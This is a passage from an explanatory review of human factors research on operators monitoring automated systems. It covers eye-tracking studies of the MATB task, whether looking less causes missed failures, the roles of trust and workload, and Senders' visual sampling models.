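Stasch and Mack also varied what they call cognitive control mode, or how strongly a person holds to one goal rather than switching readily between goals. To induce a stable mode, they told participants that the weather was stormy and that tracking came first. To induce a flexible mode, they said that the weather was good and that all the tasks had equal priority. After each trial, participants received a score that was higher for switching their gaze between tasks less often in the stable mode and more often in the flexible mode. The table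 shows the average number of fixations on the tracking task.

| Control mode | Manual | Automation fails half the time | Automation never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 473 | 448 | 188 |
| Stable | 478 | 483 | 281 |

With automation that never failed, fixations on the tracking task fell by 60 percent in the flexible mode and by 41 percent in the stable mode. People looked more at the gauges, the radio panel and the fuel tanks. Automation that failed half the time made no significant difference in either mode. The same 48 people worked under every condition, so differences between individuals cannot explain these results.

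The comparison is weaker evidence about monitoring than it first seems, because people with the unreliable automation had to steer by hand whenever it failed. They made 465 fixations on the tracking task across both modes, compared with 476 under manual control. If they looked at the full manual rate during the half of the time they steered by hand, that half accounts for 238 fixations and the automated half for the other 227. People would then have looked almost as often when the automation was steering as when they steered themselves. The real number for the automated half could be lower, since sudden takeovers may have caused extra looks during manual steering.

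The experiment also shows that how much people look depends on their priorities as well as on the automation. With the same flawless automation, people made about half as many fixations again when the instructions and scores favoured tracking. This may matter when comparing results between laboratories, because they do not all give participants the same priorities.

### Three displays with different reliability

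In all of these experiments, each person had one automated task at a time. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. They divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, rather than looking most at the 70 percent display, as they would have if they had matched their looking to reliability. They also detected failures about as well on one display as on another.

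Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, where people form one opinion of the whole system and apply it to every part. The experiment had four times as many participants as the replication, so it had a good chance of revealing any large difference.

The two findings are compatible if people respond to reliability but do not judge each display separately. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had only one automated task, so their opinion of the whole system was also their opinion of that task. A person who forms one opinion of three displays is judging a system that is right about 83 percent of the time, and has no reason to treat the displays differently. On this view, people would look less if all three displays became more reliable, but not if only one did. Testing this would require groups whose systems differ in average reliability.

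People may also never have learned how reliable each display was. They can learn the reliability of a single system fairly quickly. After 20 minutes, Onnasch and colleagues' four alarm groups rated their alarms as 67, 72, 80 and 87 percent reliable on average, which is the correct order, although the two groups with the best alarms rated them too low. Tracking three systems at once is harder, and people can't learn from failures they don't notice. Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms, so they lacked much of the evidence they could have used to distinguish the displays.

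Learning becomes harder still when failures are rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three video feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34 percent identified the miss. Trust rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did, so people using the same automation can form different ideas of how reliable it is.

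In the MATB experiments, less reliable automation also gives the operator more to do. In the replication, the less reliable software left the operator seven malfunctions per block, and the more reliable software left two. Some of the additional looking at unreliable automation could be people dealing with the additional failures, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference. Someone who looks at the gauges every 15 seconds looks 40 times in ten minutes, and five more looks would shorten the average interval only to about 13 seconds.

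Rare failures could also reduce looking by giving people less reason to expect one. An experimenter would have to vary the number of malfunctions while the software kept correcting the same percentage to separate reliability from the frequency of failures. Bagheri and Jamieson came closest when they compared detection only in blocks with 87.5 percent reliability. The group with constant reliability still did worse than the groups with alternating reliability, but Bagheri and Jamieson didn't report the same comparison for gaze.

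Finally, people may look less at reliable automation only when they have a better use for the time. In the MATB, they can spend it on the joystick task, where even a short interruption lets the target drift. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, people who looked away from the most reliable display had two other automated displays to watch, and checking all three in turn may have been easiest. In the 1993 experiment, people detected nearly all failures when the gauges were their only task, which indirectly supports this explanation. Repeating that single-task condition with an eye tracker would show whether people also look equally often at the gauges regardless of how reliable the automation is.

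## Do people who look less miss more failures?

If people look at reliable automation less often but still catch its failures, they have only saved themselves some effort. In Bagheri and Jamieson's replication of the 1993 experiment, the group that looked at the gauges least also caught the fewest failures. This is consistent with looking less causing misses, but the group also had the most reliable software, which could have led to misses in some other way.

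### The correlation between gaps and detection

Bagheri and Jamieson found that longer mean times between fixations on the gauges tended to go with a smaller share of failures caught (r = −0.57). Variation in these times was associated with about a third of the variation in detection (r² = 0.32).

The correlation of −0.57 comes from 189 pairs of values, each describing one person in one ten-minute block. These pairs are probably not independent, because only 24 people took part and someone who seldom looks in one block is likely to seldom look in the next. The 95 percent confidence interval would be about −0.66 to −0.47 with 189 independent pairs, and −0.79 to −0.22 with 24. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much weaker than −0.57.

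A bigger problem is that the correlation pools all four groups. The group with constant 87.5 percent reliability had both the longest gaps and the worst detection, and a difference like that can create a correlation even if looking makes no difference to anyone within a group. Group membership went with about 84 percent of the variation between people in gaps. For detection, the test result was F(3,20) = 11.92, and the same conversion gives

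3 × 11.92 / (3 × 11.92 + 20) = 0.64

Suppose that, within each group, people who looked more often caught no more failures than people who looked less often. The correlation across all 24 people's averages could still be as strong as

−√(0.84 × 0.64) = −0.73

It would reach this value if one group stood apart from the other three on both measures, which is roughly what happened. Scores for single blocks are noisier than averages, so the correlation across blocks would be weaker than −0.73, perhaps close to −0.57. The group difference might therefore explain the whole correlation.

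This matters because reliability may also affect detection without changing how often people look. Someone who expects few failures may glance at a slightly shifted pointer and take it for normal wavering. Finding a failure can also lead people to look more often, by reminding them to check.

The gaps in the constant 87.5 percent group shrank towards those of the other groups from the fourth block on, but Bagheri and Jamieson saw no sign of this change in the detection scores. If long gaps were the main cause of the misses, detection should have improved as the gaps got shorter, so this result counts against a simple link between looking less and missing more failures. However, the evidence that the gaps shrank is weak, and this group had only two failures per block to find, so its scores were too noisy to show a modest improvement.

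### People who caught a failure and people who missed it

Researchers can avoid the problem of pooled groups by giving everyone the same automation and comparing those who catch a failure with those who miss it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, did this with experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers and pilots share decisions. The controllers had an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without it.

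Controllers who missed this conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it, while those who caught it had not. The comparison with manual work makes it unlikely that those who missed it were simply people who never look at the radar much. But the result depends on a single conflict, and a controller who happened to look away at the wrong moment counts the same as one who had stopped checking. Controllers who left more of the work to the aid may also have thought less about what they saw on the radar.

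In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues also found that 34 percent of people caught a single miss by the automation and 67 percent caught a single false alarm. People who caught the failures spent longer looking at the centre video feed and moved their gaze to it more often than people who did not. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern.

The scan-pattern comparison covered the minute before the failure began and the minute after, so it cannot show whether complex scanning helped people catch the false alarm or resulted from catching it.

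Bruder and Hasse (2020), in *What the eyes reveal*, provide better evidence on timing. They recorded the eye movements of 101 people monitoring an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. When people caught a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, particularly shortly before and during the failure.

How much people look shortly before a failure matters most, because a failure that has not started cannot prompt them to look more. These early looks cannot reveal the failure, but they may help people notice it in two ways. Someone who has been checking often will probably check again soon, and someone who has just seen the normal reading may more easily notice a change. People who were alert at that moment may also have both looked more and noticed more, without the extra looks making any difference.

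Bruder and Hasse also report that eye movements predicted about 75.6 percent of the detections. Whether that is a good result depends on how many failures people caught and how often the method wrongly predicted a detection. If people caught three-quarters of the failures, for example, predicting a detection every time would be right 75 percent of the time. The differences in looking before the failure are therefore more informative than the prediction rate.

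None of these researchers controlled how much each person looked, so workload could still explain part of the link. In their earlier experiment with three displays of different reliability, Foroughi and colleagues found that people detected automation failures less well under high workload. A busy person has less time to look at each display and less attention for what it shows, so they could look less and miss more failures even if looking itself had little effect on detection.

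### Pilots who looked more and caught fewer failures

In the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues, one group looked at the gauges more than the others but did not catch more failures. The student pilots had to notice system failures on the gauges, each lasting 30 seconds. If they missed one, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded. Some failures occurred during simple flying (low workload) and others while the pilots inspected a target with the camera (high workload).

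Under low workload, all four groups caught every failure, although the share of time they spent looking at the gauges ranged from 5.7 to 18.6 percent. Participants had 30 seconds to notice a failure and little else to do, so occasional looks were enough. Under high workload, the groups differed widely. In the table, the time to first look starts at the alert, or at the failure for the group without an alert.

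| Alert | Time on gauges, low workload | Failures caught, high workload | Time to first look, high workload | Response time, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 s | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 s | 4.8 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 s | 23.3 s |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4.0 s | 14.8 s |

Pilots whose alert mostly missed failures spent the most time looking at the gauges, but under high workload they caught only 58 percent of failures, compared with 92 percent for pilots with no alert. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the extra looking did not help them detect failures.

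The percentages of time on the gauges come only from periods of low workload, so this result does not show that looking is useless. The misses happened while pilots were zooming and panning the camera, when they may have hardly looked at the gauges. A pilot can check carefully in quiet periods and stop when busy, so an average from the quiet periods is a poor guide to whether that pilot was looking when a failure occurred.

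The times to first look do come from periods of high workload. Pilots with frequent false alarms took 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges after an alert than pilots with a perfect alert, and about 18.5 seconds longer to respond. On these figures, about three-fifths of the delay in responding came from looking late. Wickens and colleagues attribute the rest to pilots checking the gauges to confirm that the alert was genuine. The pilots with frequent false alarms caught only 42 percent of failures, so looking late probably contributed to their misses as well as their slow responses.

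In the group without an alert, pilots responded after 11.5 seconds on average but first looked at the gauges after 19 seconds on average. They can hardly have responded to most failures before looking at the gauges, so the two averages probably cover different sets of failures. If the same is true of the other groups, the three-fifths figure is only a rough estimate.

### Failures that people looked at and still missed

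Leaving aside peripheral vision, a person catches a silent failure only by looking at it in time and then recognising it. So

share caught = share looked at in time × share recognised once looked at

To tell which factor causes a low detection rate, researchers need to know whether the person looked at each failure. Two studies of aviation tasks come close to providing this information.

Sarter and colleagues studied how airline pilots monitor automation. Mumaw (2000) describes the design in *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave before the team had analysed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for one of two US airlines made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers created events that a pilot should notice, such as artificial changes to the labels that show what the autopilot and autothrottle are doing. They recorded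 the pilots' eye movements and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation, to find out whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan poorly or because they understand the system poorly.

In one event, the autopilot was in VNAV ALT during cruise, a mode that keeps the aircraft at its altitude when it reaches the point where it should start to descend. According to Mumaw and Billman, only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the correct mode before that point. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label showing the wrong mode and done nothing about it, so the remaining seven apparently never looked at it.

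If the four pilots who got the mode right had all looked at the label, then 13 pilots looked and four of them acted, while none of the seven who did not look acted. This is what we would expect if looking is necessary but often not enough. With so few pilots, however, it is weak evidence even that looking helps. If looking made no difference, the chance that all four successful pilots would be among the 13 who looked is

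(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 0.15

The nine pilots who looked and did nothing are more informative. They may have failed to take in the mode label, or read it correctly without realising what the mode would do. Looking more often would not have helped pilots who did not know what the label meant. Many of the pilots whose aircraft did not descend were surprised and did not understand what had happened. Sarter and colleagues concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes contributed to the problem, along with automation whose state is hard to see. They also found that pilots monitored basic flight readings much more than indications of how the automation was set up.

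Accident reports could overstate how much looking away explains. Mumaw and Billman describe a Commercial Aviation Safety Team review of 18 accidents and serious incidents in which crews lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. In all 18, the crew's attention had first moved away from managing the flight path. The review does not cover how often crews turn their attention elsewhere on flights that end normally, so it cannot show how much this raises the risk. The team also found other contributing factors, including poor understanding of the automation.

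The other study is *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025). Twenty-six postgraduate students watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic while counting aircraft that entered, took off and landed. They also had to record the type of each of 189 text warnings, which appeared in a separate area of the screen for ten seconds each. The students were not professional controllers, but they had 40 minutes of training and had to identify 25 example warnings correctly before starting.

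Li and colleagues sorted the errors into three types:

| What happened | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student never looked at the warning | 328 | 62% |
| Student looked but did not record it | 109 | 20% |
| Student looked but recorded the wrong type | 95 | 18% |

Most errors came from not looking. Students never looked at three-quarters of the 437 warnings they failed to record at all. The system was correctly reporting a problem, so these warnings were not automation failures, but as in the MATB, students had to look at the right place within ten seconds.

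Errors alone do not show how often looking was enough, but the totals allow an estimate. The 26 students received 4,914 warnings altogether. If they recorded all the rest correctly, they looked at 4,586 warnings and got 4,382 of those right. The table compares these figures with the mode-label event, again assuming that all four successful pilots looked.

| | Share looked at | Share dealt with correctly once looked at | Overall success |
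|---|---|---|---|
| Text warnings, students | 93% | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong autopilot mode, airline pilots | 65% | 31% | 20% |

Students who looked at a warning nearly always dealt with it correctly, but fewer than a third of the pilots who looked at the mode label did so. The students had a much easier task. Each warning appeared in its own area and described a problem they had just learned to identify. The mode label was one of several on a crowded flight deck, and pilots had to work out that it would cause a problem later. How well looking predicts detection therefore depends a lot on how plainly the display shows that something is wrong.

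Even the students may have looked too late at some of the 109 warnings that they looked at but did not record. The timing of their first looks varied more for these warnings than for those they recorded correctly, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). A student who first looks after nine seconds has only a second to read the warning before it disappears. These failures were also more common when one warning immediately followed another, perhaps because students were still recording the previous one.

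The number of fixations on a warning did not differ significantly between warnings that students recorded correctly and those they looked at but failed to record. However, this comparison is flawed because Li and colleagues counted fixations on correctly recorded warnings only until the student recorded them, but counted fixations on unrecorded warnings over the full ten seconds. Equal counts over a longer period mean a lower rate of looking, so students may have looked less intensively at the warnings they failed to record.

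Li and colleagues also trained software to identify the type of error from eye movements and reached up to 80 percent precision. This is weaker evidence of a link between looking and detection than it might seem, because the software's inputs included the number of fixations on the warning, and a warning with no fixations belongs to the "never looked" category by definition.

### Moving the gauges to where people look

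All these studies record how much people look without controlling it. To test whether looking less causes people to miss failures, researchers can change how much people look, or at least how easy it is to look. In the standard MATB layout, people have to look away from the joystick target to check the gauges.

Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen. Twelve people who were not pilots did the tracking and fuel management by hand in four half-hour sessions over two days. For six of them, the software was always 87.5 percent reliable, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. The group with constant reliability still monitored the gauges poorly, while the group with varying reliability did not. This suggests that people had not missed failures mainly because the gauges were off to the side.

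People did well when reliability varied, which shows that they could see the failures in the new position, so poor visibility cannot explain the misses. Singh also found no evidence that people were trading performance on one task for another. But with six people in each group, Singh could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit from moving the gauges. Everyone had the gauges in the centre, so the conclusion that moving them did not help also relies on a comparison with earlier experiments.

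Gauges in a central position are easier to look at, but people can still keep their eyes on another task. To address this, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task in another 1997 experiment. People had to look at the tracking target to steer, so their eyes were also directed at the gauges. They were still poor at detecting automation failures.

The overlay result is the strongest evidence that long gaps between looks do not explain all of the misses. If people in the MATB missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere, putting the gauges where they were already looking should have removed most of the misses. It did not, so some of the problem must lie in recognising a failure. Alternatively, the overlay itself may have made the gauges harder to read, since two sets of moving shapes in one place can obscure each other. A group that detected failures well with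 the same overlay would rule this out, as the group with varying reliability did for the central gauges in Singh's experiment.

People can miss things in plain view when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, cited by Mumaw and Billman, Simons and Chabris asked people to follow part of the action in a video. Almost half didn't notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Similarly, someone steering with a joystick may follow the target closely and ignore a gauge drawn on top of it. Drivers have also crashed while looking at the road.

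This would fit the earlier finding that people detected nearly all failures when the gauges were their only task, since they had no target to follow and could give the gauges their full attention whenever they looked. It would also explain how the software's reliability could affect detection without changing where people look. People who have recently found several failures may pay more attention to what the gauges show than people whose software almost always works.

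Looking too little is enough to cause a miss when the failure is small and silent. But the experiments with central and overlaid gauges show that a miss does not prove the person looked too little, and that making people look more may not be enough to prevent misses.

Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes without a new kind of experiment. Failures in the MATB start at unpredictable times, so it is largely chance whether a person looks soon after one starts or much later. Researchers could compare these failures within the same person and block, which would keep reliability, workload and ability roughly the same. Long gaps between looks are the main cause of misses if people catch nearly all the failures they look at, but if they miss many of those too, it is often because they fail to recognise what they see. This comparison requires a record of gaze around each failure,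 whereas Bagheri and Jamieson's correlation uses averages over ten-minute blocks.

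## Do people look less because they trust the automation or because they are busy?

People who stop checking reliable automation may believe it will keep working, or they may have more pressing things to do. In the MATB, both are often true. The cause matters for getting operators to look more often, because warning them about the automation's faults might correct misplaced trust but would not give them more time.

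### What each explanation predicts

Most researchers in this area follow Lee and See in defining trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They measure it with questionnaires, which often separate trust in what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). The other two possible reasons people look less are workload and time on task, which covers both tiredness and practice.

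| Possible cause | Looking should fall when | Evidence against it as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust rises | Looking changes while trust stays the same |
| Workload | Manual tasks get harder, whatever the level of trust | Looking changes while the manual tasks stay the same |
| Time on task | People tire or become more practised | Looking rises over a session |

Reliability itself affects how much people look at automation, but it is less clear that it does so by changing trust. Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because in Bagheri and Jamieson's replication of the 1993 experiment, every group had the same tracking and fuel tasks, and the group that looked least also had the fewest malfunctions to deal with. Tiredness cannot be the whole explanation either, because participants looked more at automation that never worked as the 90-minute experiment by Avril, Cegarra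 and colleagues went on.

### Making the manual tasks harder

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with automation that failed only once. About half caught the failure when they had three tasks to do, while most caught it when monitoring was their only task. The automation failed once in both conditions, so workload is a more natural explanation than trust. This fits the single-task result of the 1993 experiment. But the 1996 result concerns detection, and a busy person can also miss a failure while looking at it, so it doesn't show that busy people look less.

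In 2018, Karpinsky and colleagues recorded the eye movements of undergraduates who did the MATB tracking task by hand and monitored the gauges with help from a warning system that was right 70 percent of the time. When the tracking target needed more frequent corrections, the students made fewer fixations on the gauges, as the workload explanation predicts. They also trusted the warning system less, although its reliability had not changed.

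Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, varied the students' priorities as well as the difficulty of tracking. They analysed data from 34 students, who did tracking and fuel management by hand and again had a warning light for the gauges that was 70 percent reliable. Each student worked for 20 minutes with easy tracking and 20 minutes with hard tracking. Half had a demanding target for tracking accuracy, one standard deviation better than their own average during practice, and the other half had a lenient target, one standard deviation worse.

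| Share of time on | Easy tracking | Hard tracking | Lenient target | Demanding target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Gauges | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Fuel tanks | 45% | 36% | 50% | 31% |

Students looked less at the gauges when tracking was hard and when their target was demanding, and the target made the bigger difference. With hard tracking, they cut their time on the automated gauges by about 15 percent and their time on the fuel tanks, which had no automation, by 20 percent. If trust in the warning light had guided them, they would probably have cut their time on the gauges first.

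However, participants may not have been able to look at the gauges much less than they did. Each 20-minute block contained 40 alerts, 28 of them genuine and 12 false. Looking at the gauges for 13 percent of a block amounts to 156 seconds, or 3.9 seconds per alert, and 11 percent amounts to 132 seconds, or 3.3 seconds per alert. Dealing with a genuine alert took three mouse clicks, so responding to alerts could account for most of the looking.

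The light also never missed a fault, so students had no need to check the gauges while it was green. Sato and his collaborators left misses out because Karpinsky and colleagues had found that misses and false alarms affected performance and trust similarly. The experiment is good evidence that busy people spend less time on a display, but weaker evidence about unprompted checks, which are needed to catch silent failures.

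### Less trust and less looking

The trust explanation predicts that people who trust a system less will check it more. Karpinsky and colleagues' result does not fit this well, because when the tracking task was harder, their students trusted the warning system less and also looked at the gauges less. The loss of trust is unlikely to be why they looked less. It may have given them a reason to look more that was outweighed by the harder tracking.

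Sato and colleagues suggest that busy students trusted the warning system less because they saw less of what it was doing and so misjudged it. Seeing less would explain why their opinion was less accurate, but not why it was lower rather than higher. Another possibility is that some students gave the system a lower rating because of their own difficulties. The questionnaire's performance items are about whether the system helps the person to perform well, and students did perform worse when tracking was hard.

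The trust ratings in the task-priority experiment do not fit either explanation well. Among students with a lenient target, performance-based trust fell from 45.5 with easy tracking to 40.4 with hard tracking, on a scale from 5 to 60. Among students with a demanding target, it was 42.8 in both cases. Hard tracking reduced looking at the gauges overall, and there was no good evidence that the size of this reduction differed between the groups. The demanding target also reduced looking without clearly changing trust. A second trust questionnaire showed no clear effect of either difficulty or target, so the evidence for a drop in trust depends on which questionnaire is used.

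An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern, in which trust changed without a clear change in looking. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) told half of their 40 students that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly, though nobody actually had to. The table shows the average ratings of performance-based trust, on the same scale from 5 to 60.

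| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of repeating | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating | 45.2 | 48.5 |

The data gave moderate evidence that the threat altered the effect of hard tracking (they were 4.6 times as likely if it did as if it did not). The share of time students spent looking at the gauges did not clearly differ among the four conditions. This was a poor test of workload, because students rated the hard tracking as barely more demanding than the easy tracking (51.7 against 49.8 on a scale from 6 to 126). They were somewhat more likely to move their eyes from the gauges back to the tracking task when tracking was hard, so they may have returned to it sooner because it was harder.

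Interrupting people also makes them busier. *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) reports that the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

### Do people who trust more look less?

Bagheri and Jamieson also collected trust ratings in their replication. People who trusted the software more tended to leave longer gaps between looks at the gauges (r = 0.34) and to detect fewer failures (r = −0.39). Both correlations fit the trust explanation, but they are weak: trust accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in gaps and 15 percent in detection. If each of the 24 people contributed one value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation would run from about −0.07 to 0.65.

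Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the group with constant 87.5 percent reliability left longer gaps between looks than the others. If reliability made people look less by increasing their trust, that group should have reported more trust. With six people in each group, a moderate difference in trust could have gone unnoticed, but the difference in gaps was very large.

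Questionnaires are also imprecise, which weakens any correlation with them. Suppose that real differences between people accounted for 70 percent of the variation in trust ratings and 90 percent of the variation in gaps. The true correlation would then be

0.34 / √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.43

Trust would still be associated with only about 18 percent of the variation in gaps, compared with 84 percent for group membership. People may change how often they look based on how often they find a failure, while the trust they report on a questionnaire changes little.

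Other researchers disagree about how much trust matters. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people did three 30-minute trials on the MATB. They monitored worse when the automation was 90 percent reliable than when it was 50 percent reliable, but trust appeared to have little effect. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), who studied highly reliable systems, found that people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively.

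Bailey and Scerbo's finding supports a link between trust and monitoring, but either could influence the other. Someone who rarely checks a system will miss some of its failures and so have less reason to distrust it, as the trust ratings in *Near-Perfect Automation* suggest. Higher trust can therefore accompany less frequent checking even if trust has no effect on how often people check.

People's reported trust in automation may also be a poor predictor of how they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, let 17 US Army aviators switch on automation for any of the four tasks in a version of the MATB. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they kept the automation on.

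The aviators' use of the automation depended more on the task than on their trust. They switched it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for fuel management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 24 of 68 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when they rated their workload as high. But with 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Using automation is also different from looking at it, and Ranes and colleagues recorded the aviators' eye movements but did not include them in the analysis.

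### Questionnaires about complacency potential

Some researchers have looked for a more stable trait called complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor any automated system too little. Singh and colleagues published the first questionnaire for it in 1993. Most of its 16 items concern confidence in particular technologies, such as whether a cash machine is safer than a human teller, so it measures something close to trust. In later studies, scores have often correlated with task performance and error detection.

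Merritt and colleagues (2019) wrote ten new items for the questionnaire in *Automation induced complacency potential* and gave them to 475 people online. Five items were about using automation to reduce workload, and five were about whether monitoring automation is worth the time and attention. Merritt and colleagues also asked people how often they would monitor automation when very busy in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. The table shows how answers to each questionnaire correlated with how often people said they would monitor.

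| Questionnaire | Correlation with predicted monitoring |
|---|---|
| New items on monitoring | −0.38 |
| General tendency to trust machines | −0.15 |
| Singh and colleagues' questionnaire | −0.08 |
| New items on reducing workload | −0.07 |

People who thought monitoring less worthwhile said they would do less of it, which is unsurprising because the two sets of questions cover much the same thing. The other correlations were weak, which suggests that a person can think highly of machines and still intend to monitor them. However, Merritt and colleagues did not measure gaze, and people may not accurately predict how they would behave when busy.

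### Changes over several sessions

The best support for the trust explanation comes from following the same people over time. In *Automation to Autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), 75 people completed three sessions of tracking and system monitoring with a warning system that was 70 percent reliable. Over time, their performance-based trust increased and they looked at the monitoring task less. Both changes occurred whether the experimenters presented the system as automation or as autonomy, meaning a system that works without human input.

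We would expect this if people look less as they come to trust a system, but practice could have the same effect. People who have seen many alerts may need less time to read the gauges and respond. They may also have learned how often the system is wrong, which would raise their trust if they started out too sceptical. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what the system can do. To separate trust from practice, researchers could check whether looking fell most among the people whose trust rose most, after accounting for how much faster each person became at the tasks.

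A decline in looking is hard to interpret because it can occur whether trust rises or falls. The students in Karpinsky and colleagues' 2018 experiment looked less when tracking got harder and their trust fell, while the people in this experiment looked less over three sessions as their trust rose.

### Can gaze measure trust?

Some researchers nevertheless use gaze to measure trust. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, they usually measure how often or how long someone looks at the area showing the automation's work, and interpret more looking as less trust. This avoids interrupting the operator with questions, but it assumes that people have no other reason to change where they look. In the task-priority experiment, this method would have suggested that hard tracking made students trust the warning light more, even though their trust ratings fell in one group and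 stayed the same in the other.

The same problem affects a study of 24 US Army aviators by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They took less time looking at an automated task as a sign of greater trust, and concluded that aviators trusted automation more when they could decide whether to hand over a task than when the system took it without asking. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the time spent looking at automated fuel management differed significantly, and scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ. Aviators whose system could take or return a task at any moment also had a practical reason to look at it, to check whether they were in control.

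The pattern of eye movements may contain more information than the time spent looking at one display. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed MATB data in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* and found that people with higher performance-based trust moved their eyes between displays less predictably. The review describes earlier attempts to infer trust from scan patterns as inconsistent, so this finding needs testing on new data.

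Gaze can serve as a rough measure of trust if the experimenter removes the other reasons for looking more or less. The manual tasks, their priorities and the amount of practice have to be the same in every condition. The automation must sometimes miss failures, so that people have a reason to check it. Only looks not prompted by an alert should count. People should also find a similar number of failures in each condition, since finding one can prompt more looking. Even then, researchers need a separate measure of trust to confirm that gaze and trust are correlated in that task.

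The researcher also has to choose the right display, because looking at a tablet, for example, is not the same as checking the automation. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* found that, in a driving simulator, higher trust went with more looking at displays inside the car, including a tablet.

These conditions are hard to meet outside the laboratory. A pilot who stops looking at the autopilot display may have come to trust the autopilot, or may be busy reading back and entering a new clearance.

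## How often should an automated display be looked at?

Looking less at a display is a mistake only if the display needed more looks than it got, whatever the reason for looking less. The normative sampling rate is the rate at which an ideal observer with stated goals and penalties would look at a display, and Moray wanted researchers to work it out before calling anyone complacent. The several ways of working it out give different answers because they assume different reasons for looking.

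### Following a moving pointer

The psychologist John Senders began with the problem of following a pointer that moves continuously. The pointer's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency in its movement, in cycles per second (Hz). According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result from communication engineering, regular readings are enough to reconstruct the whole movement if there are at least two for every cycle of its fastest component. The minimum sampling rate is therefore

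r = 2W looks per second

A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.16 Hz needs 0.32 looks per second, or one about every 3.1 seconds. With fewer looks, a slower movement could fit the readings equally well. If the observer can also see how fast the pointer is moving, each look gives both position and speed, so half as many looks are enough, or one every 6.25 seconds.

Looks also take time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, estimated the share of an observer's time that one display takes up:

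share of time = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

Here A is the typical size of the pointer's swings, E is the reading error that the task allows, K is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and making the shortest possible fixation. The total visual workload is the sum of the shares for all the displays, and if it exceeds 1, nobody can keep up. For example, a panel whose bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz needs 2.4 looks a second, so each look can last 0.42 seconds at most, including the eye movement.

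### Experiments with dials

In an experiment that Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz for an hour a day over 30 days. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at a dial of bandwidth W about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, not far from the theoretical 2W.

Senders then ran four similar experiments in which five high school students watched six dials. This time the rate was close to 0.18 + 0.61W, so it rose much less steeply with bandwidth. The table shows the average time between looks according to both the theory and this fitted line.

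| Bandwidth of dial | Interval at 2W | Interval from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 16.7 s | 5.0 s |
| 0.05 Hz | 10.0 s | 4.8 s |
| 0.12 Hz | 4.2 s | 3.9 s |
| 0.20 Hz | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.32 Hz | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 0.48 Hz | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |

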